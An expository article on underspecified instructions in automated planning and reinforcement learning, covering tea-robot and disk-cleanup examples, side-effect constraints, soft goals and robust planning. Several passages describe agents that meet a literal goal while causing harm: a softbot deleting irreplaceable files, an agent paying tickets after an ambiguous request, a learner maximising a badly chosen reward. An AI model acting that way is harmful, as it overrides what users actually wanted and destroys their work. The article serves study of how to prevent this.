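# Underspecified task instructions in reinforcement learning and planning

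## What an incomplete instruction is, for a planner and for a learner

A task instruction is underspecified when the instruction and all the other information the machine has don't settle what would count as doing the task the person wants done. The problem arises in two branches of artificial intelligence that deal with choosing a series of actions. In automated planning, a program receives a formal description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, and works out a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. In reinforcement learning, a program acts by trial and error, receives a number called a reward after each step, and gradually finds behaviour that earns more reward. People nearly always leave something out when they give a task to either kind of program, and the consequences differ between the two.

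*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a household robot whose user asks it to make a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones left at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard, so the robot's shortest plan is to brew those. The user wanted tea from good leaves, but either forgot to say so or never thought of the old ones. The request leaves open part of the desired result, which objects the user means (which leaves, whose cup), and what the robot may do on the way, such as moving furniture or standing on the counter. It also gives no information about how the kitchen works. Later in the example, the user suggests that the robot put a ladder by the cupboard and climb up for the good leaves, not knowing that the robot cannot climb ladders.

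### The request as a planning problem

A classical planning problem has four parts, usually written (*F*, *A*, *I*, *G*). *F* is a set of facts that can be true or false, and a state is simply the set of facts that are true at some moment. *A* is the set of actions. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), which must hold before it can happen, a list add(*a*) of facts it makes true and a list del(*a*) of facts it makes false. *I* is the initial state and *G* the goal, a set of facts that must hold when the plan ends. An action is applicable in state *s* if *s* contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the state

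*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

with every other fact left as it was. The format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 for a robot named Shakey, as Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, recount.

A toy model of the tea task needs five facts and five actions that connect them. The facts are that the robot is at the pantry (*at-pantry*), that it holds old leaves (*old-leaves*), that it holds good leaves (*good-leaves*), that there is tea (*tea*), and that there is tea made from good leaves (*good-tea*).

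| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| take-old | none | old-leaves | none |
| go-to-pantry | none | at-pantry | none |
| take-good | at-pantry | good-leaves | none |
| brew-old | old-leaves | tea | old-leaves |
| brew-good | good-leaves | tea, good-tea | good-leaves |

At the start none of the five facts holds, so *I* is the empty set. The user asked for tea, so *G* = {*tea*}.

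The shortest plan has two actions. Taking the old leaves has no preconditions and gives the state {*old-leaves*}. That state meets the precondition of *brew-old*, which uses up the leaves and gives {*tea*}. The result contains everything in *G*, so the plan is valid. The route through the pantry takes three actions. If every action has a cost of one, as Mechergui and Sreedharan assume, a correctly working planner that minimizes total cost returns the plan that makes the poor tea.

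Classical planning makes this kind of search manageable through simplifying assumptions. Aiello and Georgievski list them: the number of states is finite, the planner knows the initial state completely, each action has exactly one outcome in a given state, and only the planner's actions change anything. A plan is an ordered sequence of actions, with no explicit representation of time. It either meets the goal or fails, with no partial or extra credit for the quality of the tea.

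All this assumes that the model is right, since the planner has no other source of information. The toy model, for instance, has no fact about water, so the two-action plan would be just as valid in a house with the mains turned off. The usual convention also treats any fact absent from a state as false, which is harmless in a toy model but risky on a robot with a camera. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots that follow spoken-style requests, points out that failing to detect a book is no evidence that there is no book. Put generally, Quartey's warning is that a plan built to be correct is correct only relative to the goal it was given, the link between its symbols and real objects, and its model of the actions. The planner cannot determine from inside the model whether the goal expresses what the user meant, or whether the real actions behave like the modelled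 ones.

### A partial goal can still be a complete instruction

The goal {*tea*} leaves four of the five facts open, which is normal and not in itself a defect. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) distinguishes a complete state, in which every fact outside the set counts as false, from a partial state, in which those facts may be true or false. The initial state is complete and the goal is partial. Five facts allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and 16 of them contain *tea*. A planner may stop at any of those 16 that its actions can reach.

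For someone who does not mind which leaves go into the pot, the one-fact goal specifies the task completely, since every state that satisfies it is acceptable. The goal is underspecified only if some of the states that satisfy it are unacceptable to the person who gave it. Mechergui and Sreedharan formalize this using *G*ᴴ for the stated goal and *G*\* for the goal the person actually has. For a given model and initial state, the stated goal is misaligned with the true one if some sequence of actions ends in a state that contains all of *G*ᴴ but not all of *G*\*. In the toy kitchen, *G*\* is {*tea*, *good-tea*}, and the plan with the old leaves is such a sequence.

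By this definition, one bad plan is enough to make an instruction underspecified, even if the robot happens to walk to the pantry and so carries the instruction out well by luck. Whether an instruction is underspecified also depends on the situation. If someone throws the old leaves away and the modeller deletes *take-old*, the same one-word goal becomes sufficient, because the only way left to make *tea* true is *brew-good*, which also makes *good-tea* true.

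*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives a similar definition for agents built on language models. It calls a request underspecified when the request's content and the available context together do not uniquely determine the intended sequence of actions, so the same request can be underspecified in one context and well specified in another. Taken literally, this condition is stricter than the planning one. If a user does not care whether the robot fetches the cup or the leaves first, the request does not determine the sequence, but it can still fully specify the task. Asking whether every permitted outcome is acceptable avoids this problem.

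The planning definition has its own limit, since it covers only the last state. In Quartey's example, a robot must bring a red book from a table to a sofa. A final-state goal can specify that the robot ends up at the sofa, but does not by itself require it to keep out of some region on the way. One remedy is temporal logic, a formal language for statements about whole sequences of states. If *g* stands for "the tea is ready" and *b* for "the robot is on the counter", the formula (¬*b*) U (*g* ∧ ¬*b*) requires the tea to be ready at some point and the robot to stay off the counter up to and including that moment.

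Mechergui and Sreedharan consider only final states and note that one can translate such requirements into extra facts in the goal. For example, a modeller could add a fact *never-climbed*, which starts true and becomes false after any climbing action, and include it in *G*\*. This works only if the model represents climbing. The toy kitchen model does not, because its action *take-good* is a single symbol. If the robot carries out that action by standing on the counter, no goal written in the five facts can rule that out.

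Mechergui and Sreedharan attribute such gaps in stated goals mainly to how the user understands the robot. A person chooses a goal by predicting what the robot will do with it, and that prediction may rest on false beliefs about the robot. In their example, nobody asking for tea would think to specify that it be made with water, because no other way of making it comes to mind. A general question such as "is that all you need?" will therefore not reveal the omission, which makes it harder to deal with than simple forgetfulness.

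### The same request for a learner

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, written (*S*, *A*, *p*, *r*, γ). *S* is again a set of states and *A* a set of actions, but these are typically much finer than the ones in a planning model. A state might include the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in the kettle, and an action might be a small movement of the gripper. The transition function *p* gives the probability of each next state after an action. The reward function *r* assigns a number to each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for a policy, a rule that gives for each state the action to take or the probability of taking each one, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of the return

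*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

When *p* and *r* are known and the problem is small, a program can calculate the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning is for the more common case where the model of the environment is unknown, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains. The learner tries an action and observes which state follows and what reward comes with it. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return to be expected after taking action *a* in state *s*, and corrects it after every step:

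*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where η is a small step size and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available in the new state. The transition function appears nowhere in this rule. A robot that starts out with no information about water can therefore still learn to fill the kettle, provided that a dry kettle produces no reward and that it tries filling the kettle at some point.

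A learner can make up for a missing model, but it can make up for a missing part of the goal only if the reward includes that part, because the reward now defines the task. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 when there is tea on the table, whichever leaves it used, and that the old leaves take 15 steps and the good ones 17. For these numbers and γ = 0.99, Murphy calculates discounted values of about 0.86 for the quicker route and 0.84 for the slower. The learner ends up with the old leaves, like the planner and for much the same reason. If the reward is 1 for good tea and 0.2 for bad, the comparison becomes 0.84 against 0.17, and a learner that has tried both will go to the pantry. The user's words are the same in both cases, but in the second someone has put the missing preference into the reward.

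Murphy stresses that the user must define the reward function, and that an agent can maximise a badly chosen one without doing what the user wanted. The reward hypothesis, an old claim in the field, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Murphy leaves it open, since the answer depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not help a user who has not worked out what the number should be. Most work also assumes a reward that depends only on the current state and action, or on the latest transition, which is too little information to judge whether many requests have been carried out. In Murphy's example, an agent in the video game Minecraft is told to shear a sheep for its wool, and a single state may not show whether it has done so. A cup of tea on a table likewise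 may not show which leaves went into it.

Options help connect a learner's fine-grained world with a planner's coarse one. An option is a reusable piece of behaviour that lasts for several steps, such as "fetch the good leaves". It consists of the set of states in which it can start, the policy it follows while it runs, and a rule giving the probability that it stops in each state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an ordinary action is an option that lasts exactly one step. An option looks much like a planning action, and later work often pairs the two, but they carry different guarantees. *Take-good* in the planning model always ends with good leaves in the gripper. The corresponding option may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or dropped the tin, and Quartey warns that an option can stop without having achieved its intended effect.

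A labelling function supplies the missing check. It takes a low-level state and returns the set of high-level facts that are true in it, for example that *tea* holds and *good-leaves* does not. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses it to link the decision process in which an agent learns to the planning model that describes the task. In the paper's Minecraft-like test world, the planning action "get wood" corresponds to a series of moves up, down, left and right that ends on a square containing wood, and the labelling function connects that square with the fact *has-wood*. Labels are meant to group many low-level states together, so a labelling function can also hide a gap. If it detects tea but cannot tell the leaves apart, any reward computed from its labels is the same for both cups, however carefully the formal goal is written.

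### Four kinds of gap, each in two forms

The most direct way to sort these omissions is by the role of the missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, distinguishes three roles. Goal information covers the intended final state, what to deliver and what counts as finished. Context covers the objects, inputs and surroundings needed to produce it. Constraints cover which actions are permitted, what needs approval and what must stay as it is. In the *AM-Bench* runs, unclear goals mainly kept agents from finishing, while unclear constraints mainly led to violations. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme but separates inputs, such as which file or database to use, from the rest of the context.

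Planning needs a fourth kind, the model, which specifies what each action requires and what it changes. The model is half of a classical planner's input, but users of a language-model agent rarely write it down, so neither scheme has a separate category for it.

In each kind of gap, the information is either ambiguous, meaning it has several reasonable readings, or missing, meaning the person left out a requirement.

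| Gap | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Make me something hot" | A request for tea, with no mention of good leaves |
| Context | "Use the tin in the cupboard", where there are two tins | No indication of whose cup to use |
| Constraint | "Be careful in the kitchen" | No mention that the counter is off limits |
| Model | "The pantry door sticks", which might mean push harder or use a key | No statement that brewing needs water |

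Researchers define "underspecification" differently. Pu and colleagues reserve it for missing information and put requests with several valid readings in a separate category, semantic ambiguity. She and colleagues regard ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as a relation between a request and its context. Huang and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover both missing information and ambiguity. Their usage suits a comparison of planners and learners better, because either problem can lead a program to an unwanted outcome. In one case that She and colleagues discuss, a single word is enough to cause this. A user tells an agent to "handle" a request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or reporting it back, and the agent takes it as permission to pay overdue tickets.

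The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp either. The preference for good leaves is a goal gap if one thinks of the finished tea and a context gap if one thinks of the two tins, and Huang and colleagues say only that each of their altered tasks *primarily* targets one kind. Whether anyone will notice a gap depends more on whether the information is ambiguous or missing. A vague phrase is at least in the text, where the agent can query it. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34 that loses its age range and becomes a request for all users. The shorter request is a valid task with a definite answer, so they treat such cases as new tasks and filter them out of their tests. A person who leaves out an age range they wanted has no such filter, and the agent could not tell from the remaining text that a condition was missing.

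## An incomplete goal: the software agent told to free disk space

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, describe a software agent whose user tells it to reduce disk usage below 90%. The agent succeeds, but an inspection shows that it deleted irreplaceable LaTeX files, the source text of scientific documents, without first backing them up to tape.

Weld and Etzioni invented the scenario, but Etzioni's group at the University of Washington had built a real agent of this kind, a "softbot" (software robot) that used an automated planner to choose UNIX commands. The group had already noticed a related problem. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal give the example of a softbot that has to find out which file is named *core-dump*. It could satisfy that goal by renaming the user's paper to *core-dump*, and the user would lose the paper if someone then deleted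 that file. They therefore marked such goals so that the softbot could reach them only by looking, without changing what it was asked to find out. This remedy doesn't work for the disk task, because the user wants something to change but hasn't said which changes are acceptable.

### Why the deletion counts as a correct plan

A sound planner returns only plans that achieve the goal, provided its model is right. Etzioni and Weld (1994) point out in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* that soundness is not enough here, because many plans may achieve the same goal with different side effects. Deleting the files brings disk use below 90%, so a sound planner may return a plan that deletes them.

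Wellman and Doyle had explained the underlying difficulty three years earlier in *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (1991). A goal provides "no basis for choosing among alternative plans" that achieve it. In their example, a hungry monkey has the goal of having bananas. Outcomes with bananas can differ in how good the bananas are, how long the monkey took to get them, and whether it slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes may be worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas.

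Wellman and Doyle suggest reading a goal as a preference that holds when all else is equal. On that reading, "disk use below 90%" ranks two outcomes only if they are the same in every other respect. It does not rank a disk with free space and no thesis against a full disk that still holds the thesis. A classical planner still treats the first as success and the second as failure.

Suppose a 100-megabyte (MB) disk contains three files: a 73 MB system file that the agent cannot change, a 12 MB thesis, and a 10 MB cache of temporary data that a program can download again. Together they fill 95% of the disk. The planning goal has only one condition, that disk use is below 90%, and the agent can choose among three plans.

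| Plan | Actions and their costs | Total cost | Disk use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the thesis | delete (1) | 1 | 83% |
| Compress the thesis to 6 MB | compress (2) | 2 | 89% |
| Clear the cache | stop the program that uses it (2), delete (1) | 3 | 85% |

All three final states satisfy the goal, so the planner treats them as equally good, and 83% counts as no better than 89%. As in the tea example, the choice depends only on cost, and a planner that minimizes cost deletes the thesis. These costs measure the effort of carrying out the commands, not what the user loses. If compression had cost 0.5, the thesis would have survived only by luck.

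The agent that Weld and Etzioni propose accepts any plan that achieves the goal and meets its constraints, and doesn't try to minimize cost. Without constraints, it could return any of the three plans, depending on the order in which it searched.

### Protecting what is already there

Weld and Etzioni's first repair is a standing constraint called *dont-disturb*, which applies whatever the current goal is. It takes a logical condition as its argument. For the lost files they write

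dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file)),

where *f* can be any file. The condition in brackets holds if the file has a copy on tape or still exists as a file. Let *W*₀ be the initial state and *W*ⱼ the state after the *j*-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every step *j* and every way θ of filling in the variables in *C*,

if *W*₀ makes *C*θ true, then *W*ⱼ makes *C*θ true.

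Every instance of the condition that holds at the start must still hold after each action. The agent need not correct violations that existed before it began. For example, suppose the condition is that nobody else can read the files of a user named Gore. If one of those files is already readable, the agent may leave it readable but must not expose any others.

This differs from the *always* constraint, which *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) added to PDDL, the standard language for writing planning problems. *Always* requires a condition to hold in every state, including the first, so a single readable file at the start would make every plan invalid. An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so a set of these constraints can never rule out every plan on its own.

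To enforce the constraint, the planner runs a test each time it is about to add an action to a plan. It compares every effect of the action with every constraint and works out the circumstances, if any, in which the effect would break it. Deleting the thesis makes "the thesis exists" false, which breaks the constraint if the thesis is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

- *Disavow*: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new damage. This fails for the thesis, which does exist at the start.
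- *Confront*: the effect happens only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that condition is false when the action runs. Deletion has no such condition.
- *Evade*: the planner adds steps that keep the constraint true despite the effect. Here it could copy the thesis to tape before deleting it.
- *Refuse*: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

If copying a file to tape has a cost of 4, backing up and deleting the thesis has a total cost of 5. Compression keeps the file in existence at a cost of 2, so it is now the lowest-cost plan. The constraint also raises the cost of clearing the cache from 3 to 7, because the cache, like the thesis, is a file without a copy on tape. Someone would have to exempt caches by name for the agent to make this harmless deletion without a backup.

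The test is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Its influence on the rest of the search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe one, or may never stop.

When a don't-disturb constraint conflicts with the goal, the constraint takes priority. If the agent could free the space only by deleting unique files that it had no way to back up, it should refuse the request. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar hard constraint, a condition that must stay false throughout the plan, and shows how a planner can learn during the search which states inevitably lead to the condition becoming true.

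### Cleaning up afterwards

Some changes are acceptable while the agent works but not after it finishes. To search old mail, for example, the softbot may have to decompress files, and the user will want them compressed again. Weld and Etzioni's second repair, *restore*, covers such cases. It also suits their other scenario, in which a robot fixes a pothole and leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

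A plan of *n* actions satisfies restore(*C*) for a goal *G* if, for every θ,

if *W*₀ makes *C*θ true, then *W*ₙ makes *C*θ true or *G* implies that *C*θ is false.

Restore applies only to the final state, whereas dont-disturb applies after every action. The last clause of restore makes an exception when the goal demands the opposite, as when the user asks for a particular file to be left uncompressed. The order of priority is therefore dont-disturb, the goal, then restore.

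The planner works in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then goes through the actions in that plan, finds the effects that break a restore constraint, and adds a cleanup goal for each. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons it and tries the next. Cleanup actions can also break restore constraints, so the planner checks them too. In Weld and Etzioni's example, wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, and the plan must include either sweeping them up or catching them as they fall.

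Suppose the dont-disturb constraint in the disk example now exempts caches, and two restore constraints require that programs running at the start are running at the end and that files uncompressed at the start are uncompressed at the end. These constraints work as intended for the plan that clears the cache. That plan stops the program, which violates the first restore constraint, so the second phase adds a restart. The whole plan leaves the thesis untouched and has a total cost of 4, including 1 for the restart.

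A planner that minimizes cost never gets that far, because its first phase chooses compression at a cost of 2. In the second phase it would have to decompress the thesis, which would bring the disk back to 95%. It therefore gives up that cleanup goal and leaves the thesis compressed, although a completely tidy plan existed. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge this weakness. They could let the planner revisit its first-phase choices when a cleanup fails, but it might then have to search through every way of achieving the goal.

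They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, and explain that most actions in software and kitchens can be reversed. But in July 1994 Etzioni and Weld still described these safety ideas as preliminary and unimplemented, so the claim was not based on trials of a working system. A later planner called PUCCINI included tidiness in its goal language. According to *Leap Before You Look*, a user could tell it to change a fact and restore its initial value by the end of the plan.

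### Putting a price on side effects

Both kinds of constraint sort plans into acceptable and unacceptable, with no way to compare a large loss with a small one. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which would rank all outcomes, but decided against it because the planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan.

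Later planning research took that route with soft goals, which are conditions a plan should achieve if doing so is worth the cost. Benton, Do and Kambhampati (2008), in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, give each goal a utility and each action a cost, and look for the plan with the greatest net benefit:

net benefit = (sum of the utilities of the goals achieved) − (sum of the action costs).

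In their delivery example, a truck has three packages and four possible destinations. The best plan leaves out the destination with the lowest utility.

PDDL3, the version of the language that Gerevini and Long describe, works with penalties instead. The user labels a condition as a preference and gives it a weight. A plan that violates the preference is still valid, but the weight counts against it in the metric, the number that the planner minimizes. A metric for the disk could be

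plan cost + 20 × (thesis missing) + 4 × (thesis compressed) + 2 × (program not running),

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the final state and 0 otherwise. Freeing the space remains a hard goal.

| Plan | Action cost | Penalty | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the thesis | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Compress the thesis | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Clear the cache | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clear the cache and restart the program | 4 | 0 | 4 |

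The planner now selects the tidy plan, and it adds the restart because the penalty for leaving it out would lower the plan's score more than the restart does. There is no separate cleanup phase, so the planner can't commit to compression too early.

This protection depends on the weights. If the user had valued the thesis at 2 instead of 20, deleting it would score 3 and again be the best plan, whereas a dont-disturb constraint would have blocked the deletion whatever the weight. If the original request is also made soft, with a penalty of 3 for missing the 90% target, the empty plan scores 3 and beats every plan in the table. Benton and colleagues note that doing nothing is always valid when all goals are soft.

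Soft goals do not need a special planner. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) translates a problem with soft goals into an ordinary planning problem with action costs. After the main plan ends, the planner must take one bookkeeping action for each soft goal. If the goal holds, the planner can *collect* it at zero cost. If not, the planner must *forgo* it at a cost equal to the goal's utility. In the disk example, deleting the thesis would cost 1 for the command and 20 for the *forgo* action. Keyder and Geffner prove that the cheapest plan for the translated problem corresponds to the best plan for the original.

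An ordinary planner solved 78 of 180 problems from a 2008 planning competition in translated form, while the best specialized planner solved 71 in their original form. This partly answers Weld and Etzioni's worry about computation. The translation also shows that soft goals add no expressive power to a model with action costs. Soft goals make it easier for people to write down what they care about, but someone still has to think of each condition and choose a number for it.

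### Harms that nobody listed

Suppose the agent can also move a file to a public server, which adds 2 to the PDDL3 metric. Moving the thesis there brings the disk down to 83%. The thesis still exists, uncompressed, and no program has stopped, so the plan meets every constraint above. Its total score of 2 is better than the tidy plan's. But anyone can now read the unpublished thesis, because neither the constraints nor the preferences cover who can read a file. A further constraint would prevent this, but only if someone thought to add it.

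Weld and Etzioni argue that a few general constraints can cover many goals. They reject engineering an agent's behaviour separately for each task because a general-purpose agent has too many tasks and users differ about what counts as harm. The rule about unsaved files applies whether the agent is freeing space, installing a program or reorganizing a directory. It also covers files created after the rule was written. Similarly, Gerevini and Long's PDDL3 lets a modeller put safety conditions in the domain description so that they apply to every problem in the domain.

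The defence works well for harms that recur across tasks, such as deleting the wrong data, which users of recent coding agents have experienced. It works less well when the same change is harmful in one case and harmless in another. Even in the small disk example, the general rule about files stopped the agent from deleting the cache.

Weld and Etzioni list several things their constraints leave out, and don't claim that the constraints are the right way to formalize harm. The constraints don't cover using up resources, since some tasks can't avoid it and an agent that must use as little as possible may have to compare every plan. They also don't cover harm through inaction. An agent that tried to prevent such harm might annoy its users, or neglect its work to keep checking for danger. The method also keeps the usual assumptions of classical planning, which don't hold for a computer on a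 network.

A more general fix is to have the agent leave alone, by default, whatever the goal does not mention. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) does this by treating the initial value of every fact outside the goal as a soft goal, using Keyder and Geffner's translation. Each unrequested change adds a penalty of 1, and the planner looks for the plan with the fewest such changes, so nobody has to list the harms in advance. Research on side effects in reinforcement learning has pursued related ideas.

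But counting changes does not protect the thesis. Deleting it changes one fact outside the goal, that the thesis exists. Compressing it also changes one, as does clearing the cache if the program is running again at the end, so the three plans tie. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that this count does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They say a modeller could give some facts more weight than others, but that would again require someone to decide what matters.

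They also propose counting what a plan prevents others from doing later. They test this on a robot truck that must drive to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses. A beaver and a raccoon can't enter oily squares, and the truck can clean at most three squares.

| What the planner minimized | Facts changed without request | Animal goals blocked, out of three | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
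| Nothing beyond reaching the factory | 17 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Facts changed | 13 | 3 | 20.2 |
| Animal goals blocked | not reported | 1 | 38.0 |

Making fewer changes did not help the animals here, but counting blocked goals directly did. The same approach would protect the thesis. If "the user can open the thesis" is on the list of possible later goals, deleting the file blocks that goal permanently, while compressing it does not, because the user can decompress it. But the planner needs such a list, and Klassen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

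Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) write in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that planning research had paid little attention to incomplete goals because the same people usually wrote the model and the goal together, and because the goal in a competition problem is assumed to be complete. They expect omissions to become more common as planners use models learned from data, because the person who states the goal may not know which facts such a model contains. Untrained users may also expect a planner to fill in what the goal leaves out with common sense, as another person would.

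None of these methods catches a harm that the model does not represent, such as the robot's climb onto the counter. If the model of the disk does not record who can read a file, moving the thesis to the public server changes only the file's location in the model, so the planner counts one change, the same as for clearing the cache.

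## An incomplete model: the gripper that may not lift heavy balls

Even when the goal is fully specified, a plan can fail because the planner's model of the actions is incomplete. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) illustrates this with a version of Gripper, a standard test problem in which a robot carries balls from one room to another. In this version, some balls are light and some are heavy. The model's writer suspects that the gripper has an internal fault, but nobody can confirm this until the robot tries to lift something. A working gripper can lift every ball, but a faulty one can lift only the light ones.

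Suppose the user wants one particular heavy ball in the second room, and the goal describes exactly that. If the model lists no weight requirement for the action *pick-up*, the planner returns a plan to pick up the ball, go to the second room and put the ball down. If the gripper is faulty and cannot lift the ball, the robot arrives without it. A missing effect can cause a similar problem. If a dirty gripper soils whatever it holds but the model omits this effect, the planner will treat the ball as clean at the end.

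### Why the lists stay incomplete

Listing every condition that an action needs doesn't solve this problem. McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, explains why, using the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. Adding more conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. This is the *qualification problem*. McCarthy imagines a listener who objects to the solution of a river-crossing puzzle because the boat might leak and, once the puzzle rules that out, suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

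McCarthy's proposed answer, circumscription, lets a program conjecture that the only things preventing an action are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. In one example, a program has to move one block onto another, and three things could prevent this: one of the objects isn't a block, something is lying on top of one of them, or the block to be moved is too heavy. If the facts establish none of these, the program concludes that the move will work, though a new fact may overturn that conclusion. Circumscription is less useful for the gripper, because a modeller who merely suspects a fault has no fact to add, and the program would go ahead as if the gripper were sound.

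Kambhampati (2007), in *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses*, argued that planning research should take incomplete models seriously. The field had concentrated on planning efficiently from complete models, but in many applications the first difficulty is getting a model at all. Kambhampati called for *model-lite planning*, which would reduce the work of modelling but might make the planner less capable. Nguyen and colleagues accept that detailed models are feasible for NASA missions and factory floors. In a later version of their paper (2013), Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do add that users often can't wait for someone to finish the model. Machine learning could help complete it, but only with access to successful plans or experience of carrying plans out.

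### Marking the doubtful parts

Nguyen and colleagues let the modeller add *possible* preconditions and effects to an action, alongside its ordinary ones, to record what the modeller is unsure about. *Pick-up* has three certain preconditions: the ball is in the room, the robot is in the same room, and the gripper is free. Its possible precondition is that the ball is light, and its possible effect is that the ball becomes dirty.

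Each of these marks has a weight between 0 and 1, which is the modeller's estimate of the probability that the entry belongs in the true model. The weight is ½ if the modeller doesn't give one. Since each mark is either right or wrong, *K* marks produce 2ᴷ complete candidate models, one of which must be the true one, so the two marks on *pick-up* produce four. The method treats the marks as independent, so the probability of a candidate model is the product of one factor per mark, which is *w* if the model includes the entry and 1 − *w* if it doesn't.

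A plan π counts as valid if it reaches the goal in at least one candidate model, which is a very weak requirement. Its *robustness* is more informative:

*R*(π) = the sum of Pr(*D*ᵢ) over all candidate models *D*ᵢ in which π reaches the goal.

The worked example has three facts, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Only *p*₂ is true at the start, and the goal is *p*₃. The plan is to do *a*₁ and then *a*₂.

| Action | Certain preconditions | Possible preconditions | Certain effects | Possible effects |
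|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | none | *p*₁ | makes *p*₂ and *p*₃ true | none |
| *a*₂ | *p*₂ | none | none | makes *p*₃ true, makes *p*₁ false |

If *a*₁ really needs *p*₁, it can't run, because *p*₁ is false. The plan then depends on *a*₂, which can run in any case because *p*₂ is true from the start. The three marks give 2³ = 8 candidate models.

| Model | *a*₁ needs *p*₁ | *a*₂ adds *p*₃ | *a*₂ deletes *p*₁ | Goal reached | Probability, all weights 0.5 | Probability, first weight 0.9 |
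|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 7 | no | no | yes | yes | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 8 | no | no | no | yes | 0.125 | 0.025 |

With equal weights, the plan succeeds in six of eight equally likely models, so *R* = 6 × 0.125 = 3/4. Now suppose the modeller is fairly sure that *a*₁ needs *p*₁ and gives that mark a weight of 0.9. Models 1 and 2 then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 each, and models 5 to 8 have 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 each. The robustness falls to

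*R* = 2 × 0.225 + 4 × 0.025 = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55.

A shorter calculation gives both results. The third mark makes no difference, because *p*₁ is already false and nothing later in the plan needs it. The plan fails only if *a*₁ needs *p*₁ and *a*₂ doesn't add *p*₃, so its robustness is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in the first case and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 in the second.

### What happens when an action fails

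The plan succeeds in models 1 and 2 only because Nguyen and colleagues assume that when an action's preconditions don't hold, the state stays the same and the robot goes on to the next action. In the dissertation *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models*, which extends this work, Nguyen (2014) calls this *generous* execution and compares it with the stricter STRIPS convention, under which one inapplicable action makes the whole plan fail. Under the STRIPS convention, the plan fails in all of the first four models, which lowers its robustness from 0.75 to 0.5 with equal weights, and from 0.55 to 0.1 with the weight of 0.9.

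The convention can also change which plan is best. With the weight of 0.9, doing *a*₂ alone has a robustness of 0.5 under either convention. Adding *a*₁ before it raises the robustness to 0.55 under generous execution, where *a*₁ can only help. Under strict execution, adding *a*₁ lowers the robustness to 0.1, because *a*₁ will probably fail and *a*₂ will then never run.

In the 2013 version, Nguyen and colleagues argue that planners need the generous convention when models are incomplete, because some actions are bound to fail and a planner can't add backup actions if the first failure ends the plan. They say the choice depends on whether the user wants the robot to carry on after a failure or to stop and plan again. But the generous convention assumes that a failed action does no harm, which is optimistic for a physical robot, since a faulty gripper might lift a heavy ball halfway and drop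 it on something.

### Turning doubt about actions into doubt about the start

Nguyen and colleagues find robust plans by translating the problem into *conformant probabilistic planning*, for which planners already existed. Such a planner takes a set of possible initial states with their probabilities and searches for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a required probability, without any observations along the way.

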